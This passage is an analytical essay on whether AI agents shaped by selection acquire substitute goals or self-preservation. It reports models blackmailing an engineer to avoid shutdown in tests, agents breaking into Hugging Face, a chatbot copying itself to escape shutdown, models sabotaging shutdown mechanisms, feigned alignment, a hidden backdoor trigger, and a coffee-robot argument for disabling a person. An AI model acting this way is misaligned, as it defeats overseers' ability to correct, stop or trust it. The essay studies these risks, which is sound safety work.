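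Pope also denies that the Stone Age was humanity's training and the modern world its deployment, because a child born today learns her values in the modern world. On this account, ancient and modern people resemble two training runs of the same system on different data, whereas B1 is a single finished system in a new place. Upbringing gives people values that resemble what they have found rewarding, though this match is also imperfect. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without any, but most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it also killed someone they loved, even though pleasure is part of what trained them.

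These are good reasons not to predict a language model's goals from the history of human reproduction, but they are less reassuring about evolved agents. Ackley and Littman's creatures have the same two levels as people, with genes that shape tastes and tastes that guide learning. The docking robots have only one level, since selection acts directly on the weights that steer them, yet B1 still pursues the lamp. Direct access to the weights would let the designer repair B1 easily once she noticed the problem, but it would not help her notice it if she never moved the lamp.

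Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, rejects the premise that evolution selected people for fitness, because he sees fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene for paleness and 80 copies of its dark alternative. He removes some of the darker moths, and the rest pass on 5,400 copies of the pale gene and 2,600 of the dark one. The genes' fitnesses, measured as copies passed on per original copy, are therefore 45 and 32.5. But the breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say he was trying to produce moths with high fitness. Natural selection also favours particular traits, and the traits it favours can change. Dark moths did better in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale moths did better again once the air was cleaner.

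By this standard, people have stayed fairly close to what selection favoured. They still desire sex, look after children and limit their families when children are a burden. Foragers had smaller families than farmers long before modern contraception. A developer can keep the same criterion throughout an AI's training, so Sotala expects the AI to stay closer to that criterion than people have to what selection favoured.

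Sotala's account correctly describes B1, which turns towards the lamp because selection favoured doing so, but it would do little to reassure B1's designer. Another thousand generations under the same criterion would not help unless the designer also moved the lamp away from the dock.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that humans are an enormous success by any reasonable evolutionary measure, more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence regularly led animals to stop reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of civilisations built by earlier species that died out this way, but we have found none. And if most people did lose interest in having children, the genes of those who still wanted them would become more common.

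Commenters on Cannell's essay replied that selection within a species favours genes that become more common than their rivals, even if the species as a whole suffers. Suppose the carriers of a gene leave 5 percent more offspring than everyone else, so the gene eventually spreads to the whole population, but by then it has lowered everyone's reproduction by 10 percent. The average number of offspring will then be 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 of its original value. Selection has made the species less successful, so the size of the human population is a doubtful measure of what selection favoured. The commenters also pointed out that people who can choose often have fewer children than they could.

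Cannell answers that these details do not matter as long as humans have not gone extinct, which is what failure would mean in the analogy. This is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence always leads to disaster, but people want more from AI than to avoid extinction. A species can flourish while most of its members pursue something other than reproduction, and an AI industry could likewise flourish while its products pursued something other than their designers' goals.

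Steven Byrnes, a researcher who compares AI with the brain, reviewed this dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (2025). Byrnes also considers human evolution a poor analogy for AI training, but he thinks the danger remains without it. He is mainly concerned with autonomous learning, in which a system comes up with new ideas, keeps the ones that work and builds on them without more data from people. Humans went from stone tools to satellites this way. Such a system may have options that nobody considered during its training, much as contraception gave people an option their ancestors lacked. Two goals that had always led to the same action might then lead to different ones.

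### What happens when developers train for good behaviour

Experiments on language models now provide more direct evidence than any analogy. They test whether a trait that developers train in one setting will appear in others. However, these models are not evolved agents in the strict sense, because gradient descent adjusts a single network without competition between variants.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why some of Anthropic's Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model working for a company reads emails revealing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. Almost all of the Claude 4 models' safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training did not prepare the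 models for the unfamiliar setting, so they fell back on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict huge amounts of text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. The table gives the results of several kinds of training for Claude Sonnet 4. The last column shows how often the model chose the harmful action, averaged across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

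| Additional training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI faces similar dilemmas and behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in its answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action made little difference unless the answers also explained why it was right. The advice data contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas but worked as well, even though the AI in the advice conversations was never in danger and only talked. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal in the advice data too. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without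 this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19 percent.

The model trained on giving advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on the dilemma data improved scores on that assessment much less. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than later models did, which a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed.

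Changing a model's predictions about how AIs in general behave also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that later training weakens the effects of pretraining data on a model's alignment but does not remove them.

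These results are evidence against the strongest version of the substitution argument, which holds that training an agent for a trait tells us almost nothing about what it will do elsewhere. Training can carry over to new situations, and developers can sometimes find out which kinds carry over best. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more evidence of this. AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

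A model can also learn to behave well only where people are likely to look. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising the work of AI researcher Owain Evans, describes an experiment that mixed harmful seafood recipes with normal recipes for other food. The resulting model seemed fine in ordinary tests but misbehaved whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if it had nothing to do with cooking. Evaluators might have to guess that the sea was important to discover this, whereas B1's designer could find the agent's substitute goal by moving one lamp.

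People inside the leading companies still regard the problem as unsolved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training had narrow effects, and they had to search for training that did better. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, is also concerned that people who read Claude Mythos 5.2's reasoning may miss more of what it is pursuing, because it is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

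In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. His example is the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Pachocki also warns that good dispositions from pretraining can give way under later pressure. A model that learns to achieve very hard objectives may keep its well-meaning thoughts but distort them to justify whatever achieves the objective. Kutasov and colleagues similarly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

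Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, now works at Anthropic. Posting as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Both opinions are consistent with the substitution argument, because a substitute goal does no damage until the agent reaches a situation where pursuing it requires different actions from pursuing the designer's goal.

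Some substitute goals might never do serious damage. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) compares AIs that have strange motives to image classifiers. Small changes to a picture that would not fool a person can make a classifier mislabel it, but classifiers can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. An agent with alien motives might be similarly reliable. The comparison is weaker for an agent that can plan, since it may deliberately seek out unusual situations in which pursuing its own goal no longer serves its designer's, as people did when they invented contraception.

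## The view that breeding produces obedient agents

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 paper in the journal Philosophical Studies, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich respond to Hendrycks's prediction that selection will make AI agents selfish. They think present AI systems are more like dogs than lions. Lions and people evolved without anyone choosing which of them would have young, whereas people have decided for thousands of years which dogs and cattle breed, and most of these animals are easy to live with.

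Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. They object that we can infer little from this about what the agents will be like, because dog breeding meets the conditions too.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

A population can meet Lewontin's conditions strongly or weakly. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a space with several dimensions, including how accurately offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes to an organism usually have only small effects on its success. Some populations are "paradigmatic" cases of Darwinian evolution and others are marginal. Most computer viruses are marginal because they spread at different rates but do not mutate. Empires are also marginal because they can grow at each other's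 expense but have no clearly defined offspring.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development also differs greatly from the paradigm. The table lists the differences that matter most to their argument.

| | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Often changes that engineers make for a reason |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a redesign from scratch |
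| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors' products |
| What determines who reproduces | Survival and mating, with nobody in charge | Choices by companies, customers and regulators |

The first three differences give little reason to expect obedient agents. Bacteria inherit genes from many sources, which helps them survive antibiotics. A deliberate change can make a program harder to remove, just as a random one can. Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important. In the docking example, the robots' mutations were as random as any in nature, but the designer picked every parent, so the robots became better at charging and no better at avoiding her.

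Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that he uses "natural selection" in two senses. In the broad sense, natural selection happens wherever Lewontin's conditions hold, so it includes both dog breeding and AI development. In the narrow sense, it happens only where nobody chooses the winners. Hendrycks shows that AI development involves natural selection in the broad sense, but the evidence that natural selection produces selfish creatures comes from the narrow kind. In an appendix, he defends ignoring the difference between natural and artificial selection by saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but it greatly affects what the population evolves into. For example, owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least prevent it from having puppies.

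The charge holds against anyone who infers selfish agents directly from Lewontin's conditions. However, Hendrycks also argues that competition will push companies to give up control, and this argument does not depend on the double meaning. Boudry and Friederich answer it with two other risky technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because accidents and security failures lost airlines customers. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 revealed serious lapses at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

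Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works. They do not discuss the fact that AI failures can also be harder to notice. Everyone notices a plane crash, but an office assistant that has become slightly harder to remove causes no accident that would drive customers away.

### What control of reproduction guarantees

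Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly meet this test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems meet it easily. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing with other models and reproducing on its own.

But a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, as Boudry and Friederich stress. Its safety depends on what the breeder wants. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, some of which are dangerous even to their owners. An army that selected the AI systems that were best at killing would also be domesticating them.

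Even an agent that tries to please can do harm. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which largely accepts Boudry and Friederich's account, argues that selection for usefulness makes AI systems submissive and sycophantic. It warns that a person with unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions could become more extreme by talking to an AI that confirms them.

Control of reproduction is also a weaker guarantee of obedience when people don't pay attention to what they select. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims for a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. The entangled office assistants spread through unconscious selection. People made every decision, so the assistants were domesticated, yet they became harder to remove. Boudry and Friederich are right that this isn't blind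 selection, but it can produce one of the results Hendrycks fears.

The two sides agree about what would happen if AI systems went feral. Boudry and Friederich expect that systems that copied themselves and competed for computing time and money over many generations would come to seek dominance and resist being switched off, and they consider this a grave danger. They quote a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots inside a walled jungle fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to reproduce. They think nobody has shown that the market for AI resembles this jungle. They also doubt that highly intelligent AIs would keep evolving blindly after an escape, since such AIs could plan their own successors.

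### Foxes bred to be tame

The analogy with breeding is reassuring only if breeders can produce tame animals by selecting for tameness. The best-known test began in 1959, when the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, from fur farms. *Human Social Evolution* reports that most of the foxes reacted to people with fear, aggression or both, but a few calmly investigated the experimenter's gloved hand.

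The experiment started with 30 male and 100 female foxes. Belyaev's team let a fox breed only if it was friendly towards a person, for instance by whining and wagging its tail. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females became parents in each generation. The team occasionally brought in foxes from other Siberian farms to limit inbreeding.

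In a 1979 passage quoted in The New York Times' *Why Are These Foxes Tame?* (2019), Belyaev reported that within ten generations the foxes sought contact with familiar people and would "lick their hands and faces". The tame foxes also had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, according to *Being a Dog*, a review of research on domestication. Some had floppy ears, curly tails or unusual coats. Several domestic species share such features, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. The experiment became famous as evidence that selection for tameness alone could produce these features.

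Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) disputed this interpretation in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced Belyaev's foxes to eastern Canada, where fur farmers had been breeding foxes for decades. The farmers wanted unusual pelts, including ones with white spots, because they could sell for more. ScienceAlert notes that some of the supposed side effects of tameness may therefore have been present in Belyaev's first foxes. Lord and colleagues concluded that researchers had overstated both the experiment's results and how widespread the syndrome is. A published reply, *Defining the domestication syndrome*, accepts some of their points about the foxes but argues that domestic animals do share a small core of traits.

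This dispute is mostly about ears and fur, and it does not overturn the finding that selection for friendliness made foxes friendlier. But it does make the change look slower. *Being a Dog* says the founding foxes came from a Canadian population that farmers had already selected for docility over more than 50 generations. If so, the foxes took at least 60 generations to become as tame as Belyaev described, and he bred only the last ten.

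Belyaev's institute bred foxes for aggression as well as tameness. *Fear and Foxes*, a teaching guide to a study of the animals' stress hormones, covers both lines. People controlled the reproduction of both, so in Boudry and Friederich's sense the aggressive foxes were as domesticated as the tame ones.

Breeding an animal for tameness can also leave its other motives unchanged. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans. The birds became calmer and explored less, but they were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust. The review concludes that domestication mainly changes how easily a behaviour is triggered, and seldom the behaviour itself. These remaining motives do no harm in a chicken, because its owner knows what chickens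 want and can provide a perch. But the developer of an AI system might not know what else the system was pursuing, and selecting for a pleasant manner would not reveal it.

### Hens bred by the cage

Breeders can also make animals more aggressive by accident. Egg farmers often keep several hens in one cage, where the birds peck and sometimes kill each other. Many farmers trim the hens' beaks to limit the damage. Breeders who want more eggs would naturally pick the hens that lay the most, and some of those hens may lay well because they bully the others.

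Suppose a bullying hen lays 300 eggs in a year while her eight cagemates lay 150 each. In another cage, nine peaceful hens lay 240 each. A breeder who selects the hen that lays the most eggs will pick the bully, but one who selects the most productive cage will pick the peaceful hens, which lay 2,160 eggs in total, compared with 1,500 in the bully's cage.

The poultry geneticist William Muir tried the second method and reported the results in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). He kept hens with the same father together in a cage, and then either bred from the whole family or rejected it. In the second generation, 68 percent of the hens died within a year, compared with only 8.8 percent in the third. By the fourth, the death rate was similar to that of unselected hens that lived alone and so could not be pecked.

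Egg production rose too, mostly because the hens lived longer. Before selection, the average hen survived for 169 days of the year and laid on 52 percent of them, for a total of about 88 eggs. After selection, those figures rose to 348 days, 68 percent and about 237 eggs.

Breeding may not explain all of the sudden drop in deaths. The unselected hens lived in single cages, so comparing the two groups cannot rule out that crowded hens would have pecked each other less that year anyway, perhaps because of changes in lighting or handling. But the result is encouraging for Boudry and Friederich, because it suggests that a breeder who chooses the right measure can get peaceful animals within a few generations.

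It also shows that controlling reproduction does little by itself to determine which traits evolve. A breeder who picks the best individual layers has as much control as Muir had, but may still end up with unwanted bullies, because bullying raises a hen's own score and lowers only the scores of others. A company could make the same mistake if it had many AI agents share computers and a budget, scored each agent on its own output, and copied the best ones.

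### The exchange of 2026

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals was too reassuring. Boudry replied on his blog and then in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a short answer in July 2026, which Boudry addressed in *What Does AI Want?*.

The two sides partly agree. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he thinks some will probably get loose eventually. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller and colleagues consider catastrophe less likely under breeding than in an uncontrolled ecosystem. They disagree about how far people can rely on breeding when it is applied to AI.

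#### Breeding for intelligence

Boudry disputes Müller and colleagues' warning that selecting AI for intelligence will weaken human control, and offers the chess computer as a counterexample. Programmers have spent decades making chess computers stronger. These machines now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He concludes that greater intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Someone would have to program such a desire, or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

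The example refutes the idea that every gain in ability makes a machine harder to control. But it is a weak answer to Müller and colleagues, who are concerned with whether an AI would be *able* to escape, while Boudry mostly addresses whether it would *want* to. A chess computer can only play chess, however well it plays, whereas a coding agent can find and exploit weaknesses in other computers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were descended from models that people had selected at every stage, and they did not need a desire for dominance to break in.

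Animal breeding can't settle whether evolved artificial agents would be obedient, because there is no clear case in which people made a species much more intelligent and then had to keep control of it. According to the 2025 review, domestic animals' cognitive abilities have changed only marginally from those of their ancestors.

#### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. When anyone can copy and modify a model, they argue, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that husbandry was never centralised either. Medieval crop varieties and dog breeds came from the separate and often unconscious decisions of thousands of people. He adds that because breeders have different aims, AIs should be less likely to all converge on a single type, such as a selfish one.

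Breeders who differ in most of their aims can still share a few, so having many breeders is not the same as having none. Dog breeds vary widely in shape, but nearly all tolerate people because nearly every owner wanted that. Most people who use AI agents want the agent to finish the job, and an agent that gets around obstacles will finish more jobs, even if some of the obstacles are safety rules. Variety also gives little protection against the worst breeder. A dangerous breed of dog spreads one litter at a time, but anyone can copy a dangerous open-weight model in minutes, and nobody can recall all the copies.

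Boudry compares people who breed harmful AIs to tobacco companies that design cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. Blaming the breeder helps decide whom to regulate, but it is little comfort to the people harmed.

#### Judging by behaviour

Boudry answers the warning that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures by noting that dog breeders also selected animals by appearance and behaviour for millennia, without understanding the underlying genetics. Boudry and Friederich had made the same comparison in their paper, but admitted that breeding without this knowledge sometimes went wrong. Some potato varieties, for instance, turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

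Dog breeding does show that people can shape behaviour without understanding what produces it. Rare failures are a different problem, because AI systems operate on a much larger scale. If a model fails at random in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it will pass *n* independent tests without a single failure is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is about 5 percent when the failure rate *p* is 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can't confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 in 10,000. A breeder can tolerate this rate in dogs because each dog can do only limited harm. At that rate, a model handling 100 million requests a day would fail nearly 30,000 times a day. If one failure could be catastrophic, even a far lower rate would be too high.

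The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. This assumption could fail because an AI agent, unlike a puppy, might work out what the breeder is looking for.

#### Deception

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish agent might pretend to be docile if it understood how people were selecting agents. They reply that such an agent would have to be selfish already, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. For a Darwinian explanation to work, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it.

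Their reply works against a purely Darwinian argument, but an agent need not be selfish to have a reason to pretend. A sufficiently capable agent with any goal that differs from the designer's would have the same reason, because a designer who discovered the goal would try to remove it. Selection for a task can leave an agent with such a goal even when people control every step.

Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry answers that language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from text by people who sometimes deceive and they continue a story in the same way. In biology, a deceiver benefits from the deception, as a moth does when the pattern on its wings fools a predator. Boudry sees no such benefit for a deployed language model, because how well it deceives people has no effect on whether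 it spreads.

But Boudry also argues that deception lowers a model's fitness, because companies retrain deceptive models and select against deception in later releases. The two arguments are hard to reconcile. If companies retrain the models they catch, a model's future does depend on whether its deception succeeds, and companies cannot select against deception they fail to detect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which strong human control can favour alignment, but AIs may also evade that control by merely appearing aligned. Boudry's point about self-interest would matter for deciding whether to blame the model, but false signals are a problem for a breeder choosing which models to copy, whether or not the model gains from them.

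#### Acting before the evidence is in

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that people who invoke the principle tend to forget that going without a technology can also do harm. In his view, needless fear of nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He also thinks some European countries caused deaths during the COVID pandemic by suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, because the disease produced far more clots than the vaccine did.

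These examples are a reasonable argument against banning AI development altogether, but a weak one against stopping agents from copying themselves without permission, which Boudry also wants. The two sides still disagree about how strict the controls have to be. Müller and colleagues want centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research puts it. Boudry expects that people could survive some failures of control. He points out that defenders have held off computer viruses for decades, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. If AIs did go feral, he would use docile, well-aligned AIs to hunt them down. These would have to be both capable enough to catch the feral ones and reliably obedient, and Müller and colleagues doubt that breeders can get both.

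## The view that AI lacks evolved drives because it is designed

Boudry and Friederich find it reassuring that people choose which AI systems to copy. Other writers go further and argue that AI has no survival drive that a breeder would need to tame. Animals want to live, and sometimes to dominate each other, because their ancestors had to survive to reproduce. On this view, a machine that nobody selected for survival has no reason to want to live or to dominate.

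The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They think people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, violent primates whose intelligence helped them gain rank and reproduce. They compare intelligence to horns, which are useful but don't create an urge to dominate. Orangutans, for example, are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that because AI never passed through natural selection, in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled".

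This view is more reassuring about designed systems than about evolved ones. If survival instincts come from natural selection, a designer who uses artificial evolution might produce them in AI too, depending on what the process selects for.

### What has to survive

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, compares natural selection with the way developers select AI systems. An animal passes on its genes only if it lives long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation is a precondition for everything else it does. AI developers select for performance, choosing parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and training procedures that reliably produce useful systems. A running system does not have to preserve itself for people to reuse its parameters.

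Many AI systems hardly have a self to preserve. People can copy and update them, and run them only when there is work. One product may combine dozens of models that each run briefly. Even learning from experience does not require a lasting individual, since many copies of a model can pool what they have learned in a shared update, which keeps the knowledge after the individual copies are gone.

The docking robots partly fit this description. The computer copies B1's weights from a file, so if B1 fell down a staircase one second after its trial, it would leave just as many copies. But if it fell 20 seconds into the trial, it would lose 80 seconds of possible charging. Selection therefore favours robots that stay in working order for the 100 seconds of the trial, but not robots that last longer. A designer who wanted robots that could work alone for months would need longer trials, which would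 favour robots that were good at keeping themselves running. Drexler is right that task selection need not reward survival, but it will do so to the extent that the task requires it.

Drexler claims that very capable systems *can* work without pursuing goals of their own. Some models could draft plans for people to choose from, while others carry out limited tasks and check the results. He does not claim that AI is safe. He compares selecting AI for usefulness to breeding domestic animals, and worries that it will produce systems that please people while weakening their judgment, as some social media feeds have done.

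He also thinks people who fear AI have the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that some do not. But an argument for caution does not have to cover every AI, because some developers will build the more autonomous kind, and many customers want an agent that can finish a long job alone.

### Reasons to stay switched on

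The best-known objection to this view accepts that AI has no survival instinct but argues that it would try to preserve itself anyway. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro asked his audience to imagine a chess-playing robot. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so a capable robot whose only goal was to play chess would try to stay on. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources.

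Omohundro expected such a system to protect its goals as well. An agent that loved books would avoid any change that made it want to burn them, because its future self would then work against what it values now. By this argument, even an agent that had learned its designer's goal perfectly would have a reason to resist correction. Omohundro thought this applied whether the designer used neural networks, genetic algorithms or something else.

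The idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals is called instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Stuart Russell defended it in a 2019 Facebook exchange about Zador and LeCun's article, which a reader preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is *p*, then:

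value of leaving the button alone = 1 − *p*

value of pressing the button = 1

The robot does better by pressing the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though it does not fear death or desire power.

LeCun replied that designers would have to be very stupid to leave out safeguards, and compared this to building a car without brakes. In Russell's example, a safeguard could be a penalty *c* for pressing the button. Pressing would then be worth 1 − *c*, and the robot would press only if *p*, the chance of a shutdown, were larger than *c*. If that chance were 1 percent, a penalty of 0.02 would be enough to stop the robot from pressing the button.

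However, the penalty covers only the button that the designer thought of. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot would not have to kill anyone, since it could put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that people were trying to avoid that too. He also cited Facebook, which had once maximised clicks, as an example of intelligent people giving a powerful system a bad objective. LeCun considered the example unremarkable, because Facebook had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. That remedy works only if people can change the system's objective, which Omohundro's robot would try to prevent.

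Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a system learns to seek it. Russell's example proves that a harmless-looking goal can make resistance worthwhile, but it does not show how often real training produces an agent that reasons this way.

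### Goals with limits

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, still defends Omohundro's conclusion. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that people do not behave like this. Someone getting you a coffee, she says, does not first try to accumulate the world's resources so that nobody can interfere.

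Boudry develops a similar objection in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (Human Progress). He argues that instrumental convergence depends on goals that last and apply in every context, like those of evolved animals. A chess program "wants" to win only in a loose sense, and only within one game or even one move. It does not resist if switched off just before checkmate. Boudry thinks developers should always make an AI's goals conditional and temporary, so that it pursues them only while it is running and remains subject to new instructions. They could also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces its reward to zero.

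Omohundro was describing a robot that could predict how its actions would affect the world, but a chess program cannot represent its own power plug, so it cannot act to protect it.

The zero-reward rule also does not always deter resistance. Suppose someone is about to switch off the coffee robot before it delivers anything. If the robot complies, it gets 0. If it resists, it gets 0 if people notice and 1 if they do not, so it loses nothing by trying. The designer would have to make resistance score lower than an ordinary shutdown, or reward the robot for complying.

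Temporary goals help more. LeCun pointed out that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. However, it may still resist someone who needs to stop it on the way. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises tests in which some language models with access to tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes such behaviour to the pursuit of a goal combined with tools and situational awareness, rather than to a survival instinct.

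Tests for self-preservation in AI models are hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as only weakly positive. In one of the two studies it reviews, 16 models faced a crisis in which a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal. The models may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle or playing a role.

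Quanta Magazine raises the same problem with a story Hinton told in a lecture, about a chatbot that copied itself to another server because it did not want people to shut it down. The transcripts show that researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and that "nothing else matters". These instructions undermine the claim that the chatbot wanted to live, but they fit Omohundro's argument rather well, because the chatbot protected itself as a means to the unconditional goal the researchers had given it. Boudry's advice about conditional goals is therefore sensible, but developers cannot be sure that every user will follow it.

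Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, denies that real self-preservation could be a subgoal. He thinks it would require something like a living body, whose parts depend on each other and can fail. A robot with such a body might put off a task because it was in danger of overheating. He may be right about what a machine needs in order to care about its existence, but a machine that keeps a technician from switching it off poses the same practical problem whether or not it cares.

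### Habits copied from human writing

Language models pose a different difficulty for the view that AI lacks evolved drives. Nobody selected them for survival, but they learn from text written by people, who do have evolved drives. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel". He accepts that it can lead to harmful humanlike behaviour, but expects learned patterns to depend on context and to be easier to change than a drive that a whole organism is built around.

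In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for such patterns in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a well-known model from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. They replaced the simple agents with language models. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and each food source provided 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, send messages, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompts did not include an instruction to survive.

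Masumori and Ikegami found that when food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their population grew exponentially. They then put pairs of agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure beyond a poison zone and warned it that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table shows how often agents attacked their neighbour, with and without a sentence telling them they were players in a simulation game, and how often they kept pursuing the treasure despite the poison.

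| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Kept to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
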